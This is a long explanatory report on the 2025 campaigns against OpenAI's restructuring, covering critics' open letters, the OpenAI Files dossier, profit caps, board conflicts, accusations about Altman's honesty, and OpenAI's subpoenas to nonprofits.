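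The group accepted this and asked for more than a halt to the restructuring. It wanted most board members to have no financial interest in the for-profit arm, and the board to have its own staff and budget. It also wanted the attorneys general to remove any director found to have undermined the integrity of the board's decision on the restructuring.

The letter ends with thirteen questions for OpenAI. One is what changed between May 2023, when Altman told the Senate that the structure kept OpenAI focused on its mission, and September 2024, by which time the same safeguards had become obstacles. Others concern the board's motives, including whether it had formally approved a funding round in which investors made the restructuring a condition, and whether any director would receive shares in the new company. These questions were more useful in a letter to Bonta and Jennings than in a newspaper,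 because an attorney general could demand internal documents on these points.

### Who signed

Thirty-five people and two organisations signed the letter. They included the Nobel laureates Geoffrey Hinton, Oliver Hart and Joseph Stiglitz, as well as Lawrence Lessig, who represented the former employees in the Musk case.

Reports differ on how many of the signatories had worked at OpenAI. Goldman (2025), in *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG*, counted nine, while an Associated Press story in Newsday referred to Page Hedley "and nine other ex-OpenAI workers". The letter lists ten: nine who appear together, and Hedley, who was at OpenAI in 2017 and 2018 and appears at the top with the organisers, where the OpenAI affiliation is easy to miss.

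Five of the ten had also joined the court brief earlier that month: Steven Adler, Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo, Gretchen Krueger and Girish Sastry. The others were Hedley, Scott Aaronson, Ryan Lowe, Nisan Stiennon and Anish Tondwalkar. In total, seventeen former employees supported at least one of the two documents.

OpenAI told Goldman that some of these former employees now worked at Anthropic. It had told reporters the same about the signers of the court brief, one of whom, Todor Markov, did work there. But the group said that none of the former employees who signed the letter did. Hinton said he was glad of an effort to hold OpenAI to its mission "that does not involve Elon Musk".

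### What nonprofit control would mean by default

OpenAI's announcement on 5 May that the charity would keep control did not satisfy the California coalition. Blackwell said in the San Francisco Foundation's *News Round-Up* that OpenAI should transfer its charitable assets to an independent public trust, separate from any for-profit interests. Not For Private Gain said the change might be "a step in the right direction" but asked what OpenAI meant by control.

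OpenAI had not said where the charity's control would come from, or whether the charity could dismiss the PBC's directors. An update signed by five people (Not For Private Gain, 2025) therefore worked out what the charity would get under Delaware's default rules if OpenAI promised nothing more.

Under the existing structure, the charity wholly owned OpenAI GP LLC, which could manage the for-profit arm directly. A controlling shareholder has less power than a manager. It can elect directors, sometimes remove them, and accept or reject fundamental transactions such as a merger, but the directors run the business. The group quoted the Delaware Supreme Court's description of shareholders' control as "often latent and indirect in form".

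The directors would also no longer have to put the mission ahead of profit, and the group argued that the charity's power to dismiss them would not solve this. If the directors decided that their duty required them to put profit first in a particular case and the charity replaced them, the new directors would owe the same duty in the same circumstances and might have to make the same choice.

This probably exaggerates how much the law would constrain them. According to the California coalition's petition, PBC directors do not breach their duty of loyalty merely by failing to balance the interests properly, and the legal form exists partly to protect directors from shareholder lawsuits when they pursue goals other than profit. That makes the public benefit hard to enforce, but it also gives directors room to favour it. The coalition said it knew of no reported case in which shareholders had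 enforced a Delaware PBC's public benefit. A determined charity could probably appoint directors who gave the mission great weight.

The larger problem would arise if the charity lacked determination. Attorneys general supervise the charity's board, which managed the whole business under the old structure. Under the new structure, they could still act against the charity's directors but would have no direct authority over a PBC board that chose profit over purpose.

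The group proposed to fix this by writing a primary duty to the mission into the PBC's certificate of incorporation, which Delaware law allows. It also wanted OpenAI either to give the charity at least the powers it held under the operating agreement or to create some other independent means of enforcement. Two signatories, Michael Dorff and Tyler Whitmer, also argued for further commitments in *OpenAI Must Remain Accountable to the Public and Its Charitable Purpose*. The attorneys general imposed conditions in October, and Not For Private Gain's *November Update* named five indicators for judging whether OpenAI was carrying them out in earnest.

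### OpenAI's letter to Bonta

OpenAI's lawyers sent Bonta their 13-page reply to the coalition's petition on 15 May. It became public when the journalist Garrison Lovely obtained it and reported on it in *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General* (2025).

The lawyers began their case with the cost of computing power. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, needed more than 17,000 times as much computing power as GPT-1 had two years earlier. They added that GPT-3's development costs ran into billions of dollars. That is hard to believe, since Microsoft's $1 billion in 2019 was by far the largest investment OpenAI had received by then. But costs had grown far beyond what donors would pay. Meta planned to spend up to $65 billion in 2025 and Google $75 billion, while Musk's xAI had raised more than $12 billion.

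OpenAI told Bonta that many potential investors had declined to invest in its recent funding rounds because it could not offer them conventional shares. Lovely initially wrote that this contradicted a Bloomberg report that investors had wanted more of the October 2024 round than was available. He later conceded in comments on the article that "contradicted" was too strong. Some investors can decline while others compete to invest, and those who did invest had demanded changes to OpenAI's structure.

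After the May revision, SoftBank's finance chief said on an earnings call that, from the company's perspective, "nothing has really changed". Lovely took this as a sign that the charity's control would mean little. SoftBank may instead have wanted ordinary shares without a profit cap and cared less about who appointed the board. That would also be awkward for OpenAI, because it could then have raised the money without proposing to end nonprofit control. Not For Private Gain had already objected in April that OpenAI had not explained why simpler shares required the charity to give up control.

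Both sides relied on the charter in arguing about competition. OpenAI's lawyers quoted its statement that, to deal with AGI's effects on society, the company "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities." They argued that if OpenAI fell behind, AGI would belong to a few companies with no charitable mission. The critics cited the passages about helping others and ceasing to compete. The charter supports staying at the frontier to serve the mission, but it doesn't specify how many safeguards OpenAI may give up to stay there.

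The letter confirmed that the charity could dismiss the PBC's directors, which OpenAI's announcement had left unclear. Whitmer told Lovely he was glad to learn this but called it "a far cry" from the charity's direct control of the existing company. The lawyers and the critics largely agreed on what the directors' duties would be, but the lawyers presented the balancing requirement as accountability to investors, while the critics considered it the plan's main defect.

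Lovely also noticed that the charity would "enjoy access to" the PBC's intellectual property, which suggested to him that it would only have a licence to the technology. This may be a smaller change than it sounds, because by the petitioners' own account OpenAI had moved its research into the for-profit arm in 2019. Since then the charity had controlled the technology mainly by controlling that company. AGI was the important exception, and the lawyers did not say whether the charity would still own it.

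The lawyers defended combining a charity with a business by pointing to Mozilla, whose nonprofit foundation controls the company that makes the Firefox browser. Mozilla shows that a charity can own a business and work with commercial partners. But the Mozilla Foundation owns all of its company, so there are no outside shareholders expecting a return. OpenAI's difficulty was that it had promised other people billions of dollars in returns.

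The petitioners had suggested that employees backed Altman in 2023 for money, and the lawyers wrote that there was "zero support for that outrageous claim". A former employee who had signed the letter backing Altman told Lovely that staff were about to sell shares at the time and that "People had millions of dollars on the line". The former employee also recalled that many colleagues simply feared the company would collapse. This account gives the claim some support, though one anonymous witness can't explain the motives of hundreds of people.

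### The accusation about Musk

By Lovely's count, OpenAI's lawyers mentioned Musk nearly twenty times in their reply to the petitioning charities, which he did not run. They wrote that OpenAI's most powerful detractors had "sponsored a false narrative" to advance their own commercial interests. OpenAI had a reason to discuss Musk, because the petition used his bid to set its minimum price, but the lawyers offered no evidence that he had funded or directed the petitioners.

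Around the same time, OpenAI representatives were emailing individual members of the coalition to propose a partnership "built on trust, transparency, and shared goals". Orson Aguilar, one of the coalition's leaders, forwarded an email and the letter to Lovely, complaining that OpenAI was "now implying that we are working with Musk".

Not For Private Gain told Lovely that it was independent of the other groups, that none of its signatories worked for an OpenAI competitor, and that it had received no money from competitors, including Musk. This is the group's own account, but it is specific enough that someone could disprove it if it were false. OpenAI evidently remained suspicious, since it asked about letters like these in its subpoenas later in 2025.

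### Ekō and OpenAI's nonprofit commission

In April 2025 OpenAI had appointed a commission to advise on the charity's future philanthropy. Its members included Dolores Huerta, who co-founded the United Farm Workers, and Robert Ross, a former head of the California Endowment, one of the state's large health foundations. Fortune's *OpenAI taps high-profile advisors for its nonprofit* (2025) suggested that the appointments might be only partly about philanthropy, since OpenAI needed Bonta's approval. The appointments did not win over the California Endowment, whose current president had signed the coalition's petition.

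Ekō, an international campaigning group, tried to use the commission to put pressure on OpenAI. On its campaign page, *Tell the OpenAI Commission*, it asked supporters to email Huerta or one of three other members. The suggested message urged the commission to put board oversight ahead of philanthropy in its recommendations, and to seek legally enforceable powers that would make OpenAI's daily operations serve the mission. It also warned that removing the profit cap would give investors more influence.

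The commission was an odd target because OpenAI had asked it for advice on charitable programmes, not on the company's governance. Its members could still have embarrassed OpenAI by raising the subject or resigning.

### The transparency letter

On 4 August 2025, Not For Private Gain, the Midas Project and EyesOnOpenAI jointly published an open letter to OpenAI at openai-transparency.org. Encode (2025) announced more than 100 initial signatories, including Hinton, nine former OpenAI team members and the British actor Stephen Fry. Helen Toner, who had been on the board that removed Altman, also signed. The letter eventually drew more than 10,000 signatures.

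The signatories called themselves the "legal beneficiaries" of OpenAI's mission. Al-Sibai, in *Top AI Experts Concerned That OpenAI Has Betrayed Humankind*, quotes their complaint that OpenAI was "sitting on both sides of the table in a closed boardroom". Being a beneficiary gave them a moral claim to an explanation, but no legal power to demand one. They asked OpenAI seven questions:

- Would it still have a legal duty to put its charitable mission ahead of profit?
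- What role would the nonprofit have in running the company?
- Would members of the nonprofit's board have financial conflicts of interest?
- Would it keep its commitment to devote profits above the investors' caps to humanity?
- Would it commercialise AGI?
- Would it honour its charter, including the promise about competing with others close to AGI?
- Would it disclose the operating agreement between the nonprofit and the for-profit arm?

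Public Citizen raised conflicts of interest in a later letter to both attorneys general opposing a plan to give the charity a $100 billion stake. It objected that Altman sat on the charity's board, ran the for-profit business and had invested in an unknown number of companies that might deal with OpenAI. It cited reports that he would personally co-found Merge Labs, a company developing links between brains and computers, and that OpenAI's venture arm would help fund it. The deal was not complete, so it was an example of a possible conflict rather than proof of misconduct.

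OpenAI had not publicly responded to the August letter when an early news report appeared, according to a repost titled *OpenAI sparks trust crisis*. But it had already answered some of the letter's questions in May, when it announced the end of the profit cap and its lawyers described to Bonta the duties of the PBC's directors.

The request for the operating agreement was probably the most useful of the seven. OpenAI had published excerpts in 2019, but the full agreement, which set out the charity's exact powers over the business, was not public. Without it, outsiders could not check OpenAI's assurance that the charity would remain in control "just as" it was before.

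## The OpenAI Files: what the dossier contains and how well it is supported

On 18 June 2025, two months before the August letter, two of OpenAI's critics, the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, launched a website called *The OpenAI Files* (2025). It collected what outsiders already knew about the restructuring, Sam Altman's honesty, the company's safety practices and its directors' conflicts of interest.

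Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, had gathered public information on OpenAI for about a year and spent the last month turning it into a report. The Verge's *The ‘OpenAI Files’ will help you understand how Sam Altman's company works* (2025) puts the report's length at more than 50 pages and 10,000 words. Johnston drew on corporate disclosures, legal complaints, open letters and press reports. In the Tech Oversight Project's press release, *The OpenAI Files Document Broken Promises, Safety Compromises, Conflicts of Interest* (2025), the publishers counted over 200 sources, including testimony from dozens of former employees.

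The two groups say they had complete editorial independence and received no funding, assistance or support from Musk, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, Microsoft or any other competitor of OpenAI. This goes further than Encode's disclosure to the court, which covered only money intended for its brief. But the statement doesn't name the groups' actual funders.

Johnston described the Files to The Verge as an "archival project" that left readers to draw their own conclusions. In the much less neutral press release, Sacha Haworth, the Tech Oversight Project's executive director, accused Altman of lying repeatedly to the board, of self-dealing and of having "refused to invest in product safety". The last charge goes beyond the Files, in which the groups accuse OpenAI of cutting the time and resources for safety testing. The claims vary a lot in quality, so it makes more sense to check the sources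 for each one than to accept or reject the whole collection.

### The restructuring

The claims about the restructuring have the best sources, because many of those sources come from OpenAI itself. The OpenAI Files reports that investors pressured the company to change its structure, which OpenAI had already said in its announcement and in court papers. Fortune (2026) later reported that money raised in 2024 would have become debt if OpenAI had not restructured and lifted the caps on profits.

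Evidence from Musk's lawsuit complicates this account. According to *Musk v Altman 4:24-cv-04722*, an online compilation of the court filings, Altman shared a plan with Microsoft in February 2022 that included an aim to "Remove Nonprofit from formal control". The stated reason was "private benefit risk", the legal trouble a charity can get into if it serves private interests. The idea therefore can't have originated with the investors of 2024, although Microsoft was already an investor in 2022. Fifteen months after sharing the plan, Altman told the US Senate how well nonprofit control protected OpenAI's mission. Johnston could not have used the document in June 2025, but it supports his general argument better than much of the evidence he did use.

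The groups also claim that OpenAI presented itself as preserving nonprofit control while "potentially disempowering the nonprofit". The word "potentially" is appropriate because this is a prediction about how directors would behave under Delaware law. Not For Private Gain had made a similar prediction in May. Elsewhere on the site, the groups write less carefully that OpenAI is "trading its legal obligation to humanity" for unlimited returns. Under the May plan, the charity would have kept its obligation, while the business would have had a weaker one.

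Under the headings "Then" and "Now", the groups compare OpenAI's 2019 promise to put its mission ahead of returns with its December 2024 description of a company that must balance several interests. By the following June, OpenAI had replaced the December plan but kept the part about balancing interests. The 2019 promise was still in OpenAI's contracts in 2023. The *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), which governs the company that holds employees' equity, opens with that promise and warns that the company may never make a profit.

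### Checking the claim about the profit cap

The groups write that OpenAI "once capped investor profits at a maximum of 100x" and has now announced plans to remove the cap.

The second half is easy to confirm. Advisor Perspectives (2025) quotes OpenAI's statement of 5 May 2025 that it would replace its "complex capped-profit structure" with "a normal capital structure where everyone has stock". The passage does not mention unlimited returns, but ordinary shares have no maximum value.

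The figure of 100 needs qualifying because OpenAI applied it only to the first round of investors. *Musk v Altman 4:24-cv-04722* lists the limits that Microsoft later accepted, citing the judge's January 2026 order and a pretrial statement.

| Investment | Maximum payout | Multiple |
|---|---|---|
| First-round investors, 2019 | Depends on the sum invested | 100 |
| Microsoft, July 2019: $1 billion | $20 billion | 20 |
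| Microsoft, March 2021: $2 billion | $12 billion | 6 |
| Microsoft, January 2023: $10 billion | $60 billion, rising 20% a year from January 2025 | 6 |

These figures fit Altman's 2021 remark, quoted in *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, that the cap was "single digits now". They also support the 2023 press reports of a 20% annual increase, at least for Microsoft's largest investment. After four increases, the maximum payout on that investment would have been about $124 billion.

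"A maximum of 100x" is therefore accurate. But the groups also write that OpenAI had "100x caps on how much money investors could make", which suggests that every investor had the same limit. This mistake weakens their own argument, because with lower caps the charity stood to receive more, and so lost more when OpenAI removed the caps.

The compilation puts the total cap at "north of $250 billion". That is plausible, since Microsoft's three limits add up to $92 billion and the employees' company had a limit of $150 billion. When the Files appeared, investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion. That valuation doesn't measure how much OpenAI would pay out, but the comparison suggests that the caps could matter even if OpenAI never built AGI.

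After OpenAI announced the final terms, the Midas Project pressed this point, arguing that the caps already entitled the charity to "the vast majority of the company's cash flows", so a 26% shareholding was a large loss. The blogger thezvi quotes this argument in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*. He agrees that most of the money OpenAI might ever make would come from profits above $1 trillion, but calls a calculation that values the company at $30.9 trillion "deeply silly". The loss is enormous if one gives full weight to the most extreme outcomes, but discounting them makes its size much harder to estimate.

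### Altman's honesty

The section on the chief executive contains the most serious accusations and some of the weakest sources. *The OpenAI Files*, a summary of the site by the journalist Filonov, lists the main accusations. One is that senior employees tried to remove Altman at each of the three organisations he had run. Another is that he repeatedly lied to OpenAI's board, for example by saying that lawyers had approved an exception to a safety process and that one director wanted another removed.

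According to the Files, senior employees at Loopt, Sam Altman's first startup, twice urged its board to remove him for "deceptive and chaotic" behaviour, and Y Combinator, a startup investor that he led from 2014, forced him out. These claims became public through press reports that relied largely on unnamed sources. *Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI*, an unsigned online summary, repeats the Loopt claim but notes that Altman denies Y Combinator fired him.

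Such claims can also change as people repeat them. In the Files, the phrase "deceptive and chaotic behavior" describes the complaints at Loopt. A TechCrunch article, which NASCUS reposted as *The ‘OpenAI Files’ Push for Oversight in the Race to AGI*, applies the phrase to the 2023 attempt to remove Altman from OpenAI.

On the events of 2023, the groups briefly quote senior people. Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, did not "feel comfortable about Sam leading us to AGI". Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and then the chief scientist, did not think Altman should have "the finger on the button". Nolan (2025), in *New ‘OpenAI Files’ report sheds light on deep leadership concerns*, traces both quotations to an Atlantic article by the journalist Karen Hao about what Murati and Sutskever had said in 2023, though the layout makes them look like public statements. The groups also cite a Washington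 Post report in which unnamed senior employees called Altman psychologically abusive. When the Files appeared, Helen Toner was among the few people who had publicly made comparable accusations from direct experience. Hetzner (2024), in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*, reported that Toner, a director when Altman was fired, had said in an interview that the board learned about ChatGPT on Twitter.

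The 2026 trial strengthened this evidence considerably. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that Sutskever confirmed writing a 2023 memo to the board accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that Sutskever had thought about his concerns for about a year before the firing. Toner testified that the board had no single reason for removing Altman but had seen a pattern in "his honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight".

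*Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* (Peters, 2026) describes Murati's recorded deposition. She said Altman had told her that OpenAI's legal department did not think a new model needed to go before the deployment safety board, an internal body that reviewed models before release. She checked with Jason Kwon, then the general counsel, and found that his account did not match Altman's. When asked whether Altman had told her the truth, she answered "No".

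Murati's account largely confirms the Files' claim about the safety exception, but she says Altman misled her, an executive, whereas the groups accuse him of misleading directors. The model also did not skip the review, because Murati made sure it went through. The groups' other example, about one director wanting another removed, concerns a separate conversation.

The witnesses were not fully independent. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of the 2023 crisis, says that Murati, Toner and Sutskever had all begun to document Altman's actions before the board fired him. Murati now runs a competing AI company. She and Sutskever had both signed the letter calling for Altman's return. Sutskever testified that he signed to keep the company from being destroyed, and Murati said OpenAI had been at "catastrophic risk of falling apart". Rosie Campbell, the former employee who testified for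 Musk, said she also signed because she feared that OpenAI's staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she thought would care even less about safety.

These explanations weaken the employees' near-unanimous support for Altman as evidence of his honesty. But Murati told the court that her criticism was "completely management related", which is narrower than the Files' portrayal of Altman as generally dishonest.

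Altman rejected the testimony against him, telling the court, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson." Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reported that Musk's lawyers also raised older criticism from Altman's career. The jury found that Musk had sued too late, so it never had to decide whom to believe.

An accusation about the merge-and-assist promise, which critics wanted OpenAI to keep, surfaced in 2026, after the Files. According to Tech Brew's summary of a New Yorker investigation, Dario Amodei, then a senior OpenAI researcher, made preserving that promise his main safety demand during the 2019 negotiations with Microsoft, then found that the deal let Microsoft veto any such merger. Altman denied the provision existed until Amodei read it aloud to him, according to an excerpt quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI #16*. Amodei now runs Anthropic, one of OpenAI's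 main competitors, so his account of the conversation needs support from others. The contract could show whether Microsoft had a veto. If it did, the promise that critics wanted to save in 2025 had been much weaker than they thought.

### The exit agreements and safety testing

The best-documented complaint about OpenAI's treatment of its staff concerns the agreements it asked them to sign when they left. The Files quote a Vox report of 18 May 2024, whose writer had seen the agreement. It forbade former employees from ever criticising OpenAI or acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign or broke the agreement could lose all their vested equity, meaning shares they had already earned, which for many people were worth millions of dollars.

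Altman responded that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. He said he had not known about the provision and should have. Within days, OpenAI told former employees in writing that it had not cancelled any vested equity and would not. It released them from their promises not to criticise the company, unless the company had made the same promise in return, and removed the non-criticism clause from its standard exit papers.

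Vox then reported that Altman had signed company documents that gave OpenAI broad power over former employees' equity. These were the Aestas papers of 10 April 2023, whose opening notice puts the mission ahead of profit. The groups cite the signature to dispute Altman's claim of ignorance. It shows that he was responsible for the terms and could have read them, but chief executives sign many documents without studying them closely. The evidence that OpenAI had the power to take people's equity is much stronger than the evidence about what Altman knew.

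The groups could have been fairer about the outcome. On the site's front page, they quote Vox's present-tense description of the terms without mentioning that OpenAI withdrew them. A reader could easily conclude that former employees were still under the same threat in June 2025.

The agreements also help explain why so many earlier reports about OpenAI relied on anonymous sources, since former employees who gave their names could have lost a great deal of money. After several safety researchers left in May 2024, Fortune (2024) questioned whether those who remained felt able to speak out.

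Jan Leike, who had co-led the team working on the safety of future AI systems, did speak publicly, writing on X when he left that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He was speaking from direct experience, although he soon joined Anthropic, a competitor. The groups also cite a June 2024 New York Times report about insiders who accused OpenAI of "recklessness and secrecy". The groups' more specific claim, that the company rushed safety evaluations to meet product deadlines, comes from press reports that relied mainly on unnamed sources.

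Testimony at the trial only partly addressed this. Toner told the court that there was no clear-cut way to test an AI model for safety, and that the internal safety board's methods had become "somewhat less slapdash" over time, according to live coverage by Lopatto (2026). That suggests slow improvement from a low starting point, whereas the groups describe a decline. Both accounts could be right, because Toner left OpenAI's board in November 2023 and the main reports of rushed testing came in 2024 and 2025.

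TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* identifies the deployment of GPT-4 in India as another of the warning signs that led the board to remove Altman. Campbell testified that OpenAI had closed both of its long-term safety teams. When OpenAI's lawyers questioned her, she acknowledged that in her "speculative opinion" OpenAI's approach to safety was better than xAI's. The comparison is awkward for Musk, but it does little to answer the Files, in which the groups measure OpenAI against its own promises.

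### Conflicts of interest

The groups argue that OpenAI's directors could profit from decisions they made on the charity's behalf. They object that OpenAI counted directors with no equity in OpenAI as independent, even if those directors had invested in companies that did business with it.

Altman is their main example. He told the Senate in 2023, "I have no equity in OpenAI", as quoted in Rude Vulture's *Open AI CEO Claimed He was Doing It Because He loves it*. The Files accuse him of downplaying his interest, because much of his wealth was in companies with links to OpenAI. The site lists what The Verge calls the groups' "best guess" at his investments, including Reddit, the payments company Stripe, the chip startup Rain AI and the nuclear fusion company Helion Energy. Some were partners or suppliers of OpenAI, and others had reportedly discussed an acquisition.

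Musk's complaint in *Musk v Altman 4:24-cv-04722* made similar allegations in more detail. It alleged that Altman and entities he controlled owned about 7.6% of Reddit, and that their stake gained roughly $69 million when Reddit's shares rose after the company agreed to license content to OpenAI. It also alleged that in 2019 Altman had OpenAI sign a $51 million chip deal with Rain AI, in which he had invested.

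A plaintiff's complaint sets out what that side hopes to prove, and Musk's lawyers made some of these claims only "on information and belief", meaning without direct knowledge. When OpenAI announced the Reddit deal in May 2024, it disclosed that Altman was a Reddit shareholder and said that its chief operating officer had led the partnership and its independent directors had approved it. Altman still stood to gain, but this is how a company would normally handle a conflict of interest, provided that the directors were actually independent.

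OpenAI's general procedures for handling conflicts of interest are harder to assess. In a May 2026 letter to Altman, the US House Oversight Committee (2026) cited press reports that the directors who fired him had known little about his personal investments. It understood that the new board had set up an audit committee to review possible conflicts, including his. If so, the groups' description of the directors' conflicts as "seemingly unaddressed" looks too strong. But the House committee added that OpenAI had not disclosed any details, so outsiders still can't tell what the review found or whether it changed any decision.

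The groups also complained that OpenAI had not announced any recusals from the board's vote on the restructuring. OpenAI later said that the charity's board had approved the terms unanimously, with advice from independent financial advisers. The vote could have been unanimous even if some directors did not take part, so this does not show whether Altman voted.

The largest personal stake to emerge at the trial belonged to Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who revealed that his share of the company was worth about $30 billion, according to the Associated Press' *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). In a private note from 2017, one of several the judge cited before the trial, he asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" In another he wrote that if OpenAI professed commitment to the nonprofit and became a for-profit company three months later, "then it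 was a lie". The notes show that at least one founder was thinking about personal wealth and a change of structure while OpenAI was still purely a charity. The groups had concentrated on Altman's outside investments, but a direct stake of this size would have been simpler evidence for their general point.

### The Files' demands and OpenAI's response

The groups asked OpenAI to keep the profit caps, put its mission first and accept stronger outside oversight. They arranged their proposals under "responsible governance", "ethical leadership" and "shared benefits". According to Filonov, they also wanted a new investigation of Altman. Filonov found most of the recommendations fairly obvious and doubted that anyone would force OpenAI to adopt them.

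Later reporting has strengthened the case for a new investigation. After Altman's return in 2023, OpenAI commissioned a law firm to review the events, and in March 2024 it announced that the firm had found his conduct did not require his removal. In 2026 Tech Brew, citing the New Yorker's investigation, reported that the review had not produced a written report. Without one, outsiders cannot check how the lawyers weighed Sutskever's memo or Murati's account.

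The Files have limits that further investigation would not fix. The groups set out to collect concerns, so the length of the collection is weak evidence of how OpenAI compares with other AI companies, or of how often its leaders acted well. The count of over 200 sources is also not a count of witnesses, since the quotations from Murati and Sutskever come from one article and several accusations concern the same few weeks in 2023. As Nolan noted, the press had already reported much of the information. The Files gathered it in one place for journalists and officials, but repeating a newspaper's claim from one unnamed person added no evidence for it.

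OpenAI declined to comment to The Verge and did not respond to Fortune. It may have seen little reason to answer a collection of mostly old reports, but readers therefore got no corrections from it where the groups were wrong or out of date. *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* recounts that two months later OpenAI subpoenaed the Midas Project, sending a process server to Johnston's door.

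## The subpoenas: who received them and what they demanded

The earliest subpoenas with a known delivery date arrived in August 2025, the same month several of OpenAI's critics published their transparency letter. By 20 October, at least seven nonprofits had publicly reported receiving a subpoena, according to *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI — then the subpoenas came* (Field, 2025). OpenAI also subpoenaed three people by name: Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel; Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project; and Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute.

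OpenAI issued the subpoenas in Musk v. Altman, where its counterclaims accused Musk of a campaign of harassment. Evidence that he was paying or directing other critics would have supported that claim.

### The recipients

| Recipient | Date of delivery | Part in the campaigns | Filing in Musk v. Altman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encode, and Calvin personally | Early August 2025 | Court brief; Not For Private Gain letter; transparency letter | Amicus brief, December 2024 |
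| The Midas Project, and Johnston personally | 19 August 2025 | The OpenAI Files; transparency letter | None |
| Future of Life Institute, and Tegmark personally | Tegmark in August, the institute on 2 October 2025 | General advocacy on AI risk | None reported |
| Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) | Not reported | Not For Private Gain letter | None of its own |
| Ekō | Not reported | Email campaign aimed at OpenAI's nonprofit commission | None |
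| San Francisco Foundation | Not reported, but after its petition | Led the California charities' petition | None reported |
| Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity (CANI) | By September 2025 | Pressed OpenAI to honour its obligations as a charity | None reported |

Encode appears to be the only recipient that had filed anything in the lawsuit. In *OpenAI #15*, thezvi quotes Michael Page, a former litigator and OpenAI employee who had worked on the Not For Private Gain letter, pointing out that LASST, the Midas Project and Ekō had never filed a brief. LASST was connected to the case, though, because its founder, Tyler Whitmer, was Encode's lawyer.

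Most of the recipients had campaigned publicly against the restructuring. The Future of Life Institute fits that description least well, but it was the group with a known financial tie to Musk, who donated to it in 2015.

OpenAI did not subpoena everyone who took part in the campaigns. Field found that the Tech Oversight Project, which co-published the OpenAI Files, had not reported receiving one. Page had not received one. He joked that this was because he lived in London, where OpenAI would have had to deliver it under the Hague Convention, a treaty on sending legal papers abroad.

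There could be more than seven recipients, since the count includes only groups that came forward. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gets Conspiracy-Brained, Subpoenas Nonprofits*, which summarises a San Francisco Standard article, adds two individuals. One is Encode's founder, Sneha Revanur, who was still in college. Her inclusion is doubtful, because Calvin's detailed account mentions subpoenas only to himself and Encode.

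The other is Jeffrey Gardner, a law school entrance exam tutor who lives in New York. OpenAI sent him requests too, although Gizmodo does not make clear whether they were part of a formal subpoena. A company called Tesla Place, LLC, owned his home, and OpenAI called him a "prop" meant to hide who was really behind one of its opponents. Gardner said that he had named the company after a street where he used to live and that it had nothing to do with Musk.

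### The nine requests to Calvin

On 10 October Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, published nine requests for production, the numbered demands for documents in a subpoena. The requests refer separately to "You" and to Encode, so Kwon evidently took them from the subpoena addressed to Calvin personally. thezvi reproduces them in full.

Five of the requests concern Musk's possible involvement with Encode. OpenAI wanted documents about any part he had played in founding the group and any coordination with him in its advocacy or lobbying on OpenAI. It asked for everything Calvin had exchanged with him about OpenAI or the lawsuit. It also wanted records of any donation, loan or investment from Musk or his companies, whether or not it was completed, and of any role he had in the letter at openai-transparency.org. Some of the requests name two people who might have acted for him: Jared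 Birchall, who manages his money, and Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director close to him.

Calvin says that Musk does not fund Encode and has never spoken to it. If that is correct, Calvin had nothing to produce on Musk.

But two of these five requests also cover Meta, Mark Zuckerberg and the Future of Life Institute. Musk had approached Zuckerberg about his bid for OpenAI, which explains the interest in Meta. Including the institute made the requests much broader, because Calvin would have had to hand over any email he had exchanged with its staff about OpenAI, even if it didn't mention Musk. Calvin's organisation and the institute both work on AI policy, so that could be a lot of ordinary correspondence.

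Another request covers all documents about the bid itself or any other proposal to buy all or part of OpenAI, so even an internal email about the news reports would technically count. Encode is unlikely to have had much beyond such emails.

The remaining three requests do not depend on any connection to Musk:

- **Funding:** documents that would identify everyone who had given Encode money, with the amount and date of each contribution.
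- **Governance:** all documents and communications about OpenAI's governance or structure, and about any actual or possible change to it.
- **SB 53:** all documents and communications about the bill or its potential impact on OpenAI.

The funding request is narrower than the other two in that it requires only documents "sufficient to show" the donors, so a single complete list might have satisfied it. That list would still have exposed donors who had nothing to do with Musk. Ann O'Leary, a lawyer for OpenAI, told the San Francisco Standard that the company wanted to know about funders with shares in its competitors. Al-Sibai writes in *A Strange Conspiracy Theory Is Reportedly Spreading Inside OpenAI* that these funders potentially included Dustin Moskovitz and Pierre Omidyar, both investors in Anthropic.

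The governance request covers almost everything a group campaigning on the restructuring would write, including drafts, strategy and conversations with former OpenAI employees. thezvi objected that OpenAI already had its own governance records, though it did not have its critics' discussion of them.

SB 53 is a California law that requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and protects employees who report dangers. It was still a bill when Calvin received the subpoena, and Encode had helped draft it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*. The request mentions Musk's involvement only as an example, after the word "including", so Calvin would have had to produce his communications about the bill even if Musk had no part in it.

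OpenAI was lobbying on the same bill. Goldman (2025), in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law*, describes a letter in which the company asked Governor Gavin Newsom's office to treat some developers as already complying with the state's rules. Developers would qualify by signing a safety agreement with a US federal agency or joining an international framework such as the European Union's AI code of practice. Calvin thought this could exempt OpenAI and other large developers from important requirements. His documents could have shown OpenAI how people who wanted a stronger bill were lobbying for it.

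Calvin later wrote that OpenAI had demanded his private texts and emails with California legislators, college students and former OpenAI employees. None of the nine requests names those groups, but the requests about SB 53 and governance would have required him to hand over those messages. Kwon replied that asking for "all" documents is standard language and that lawyers for the two sides then negotiate the requests down.

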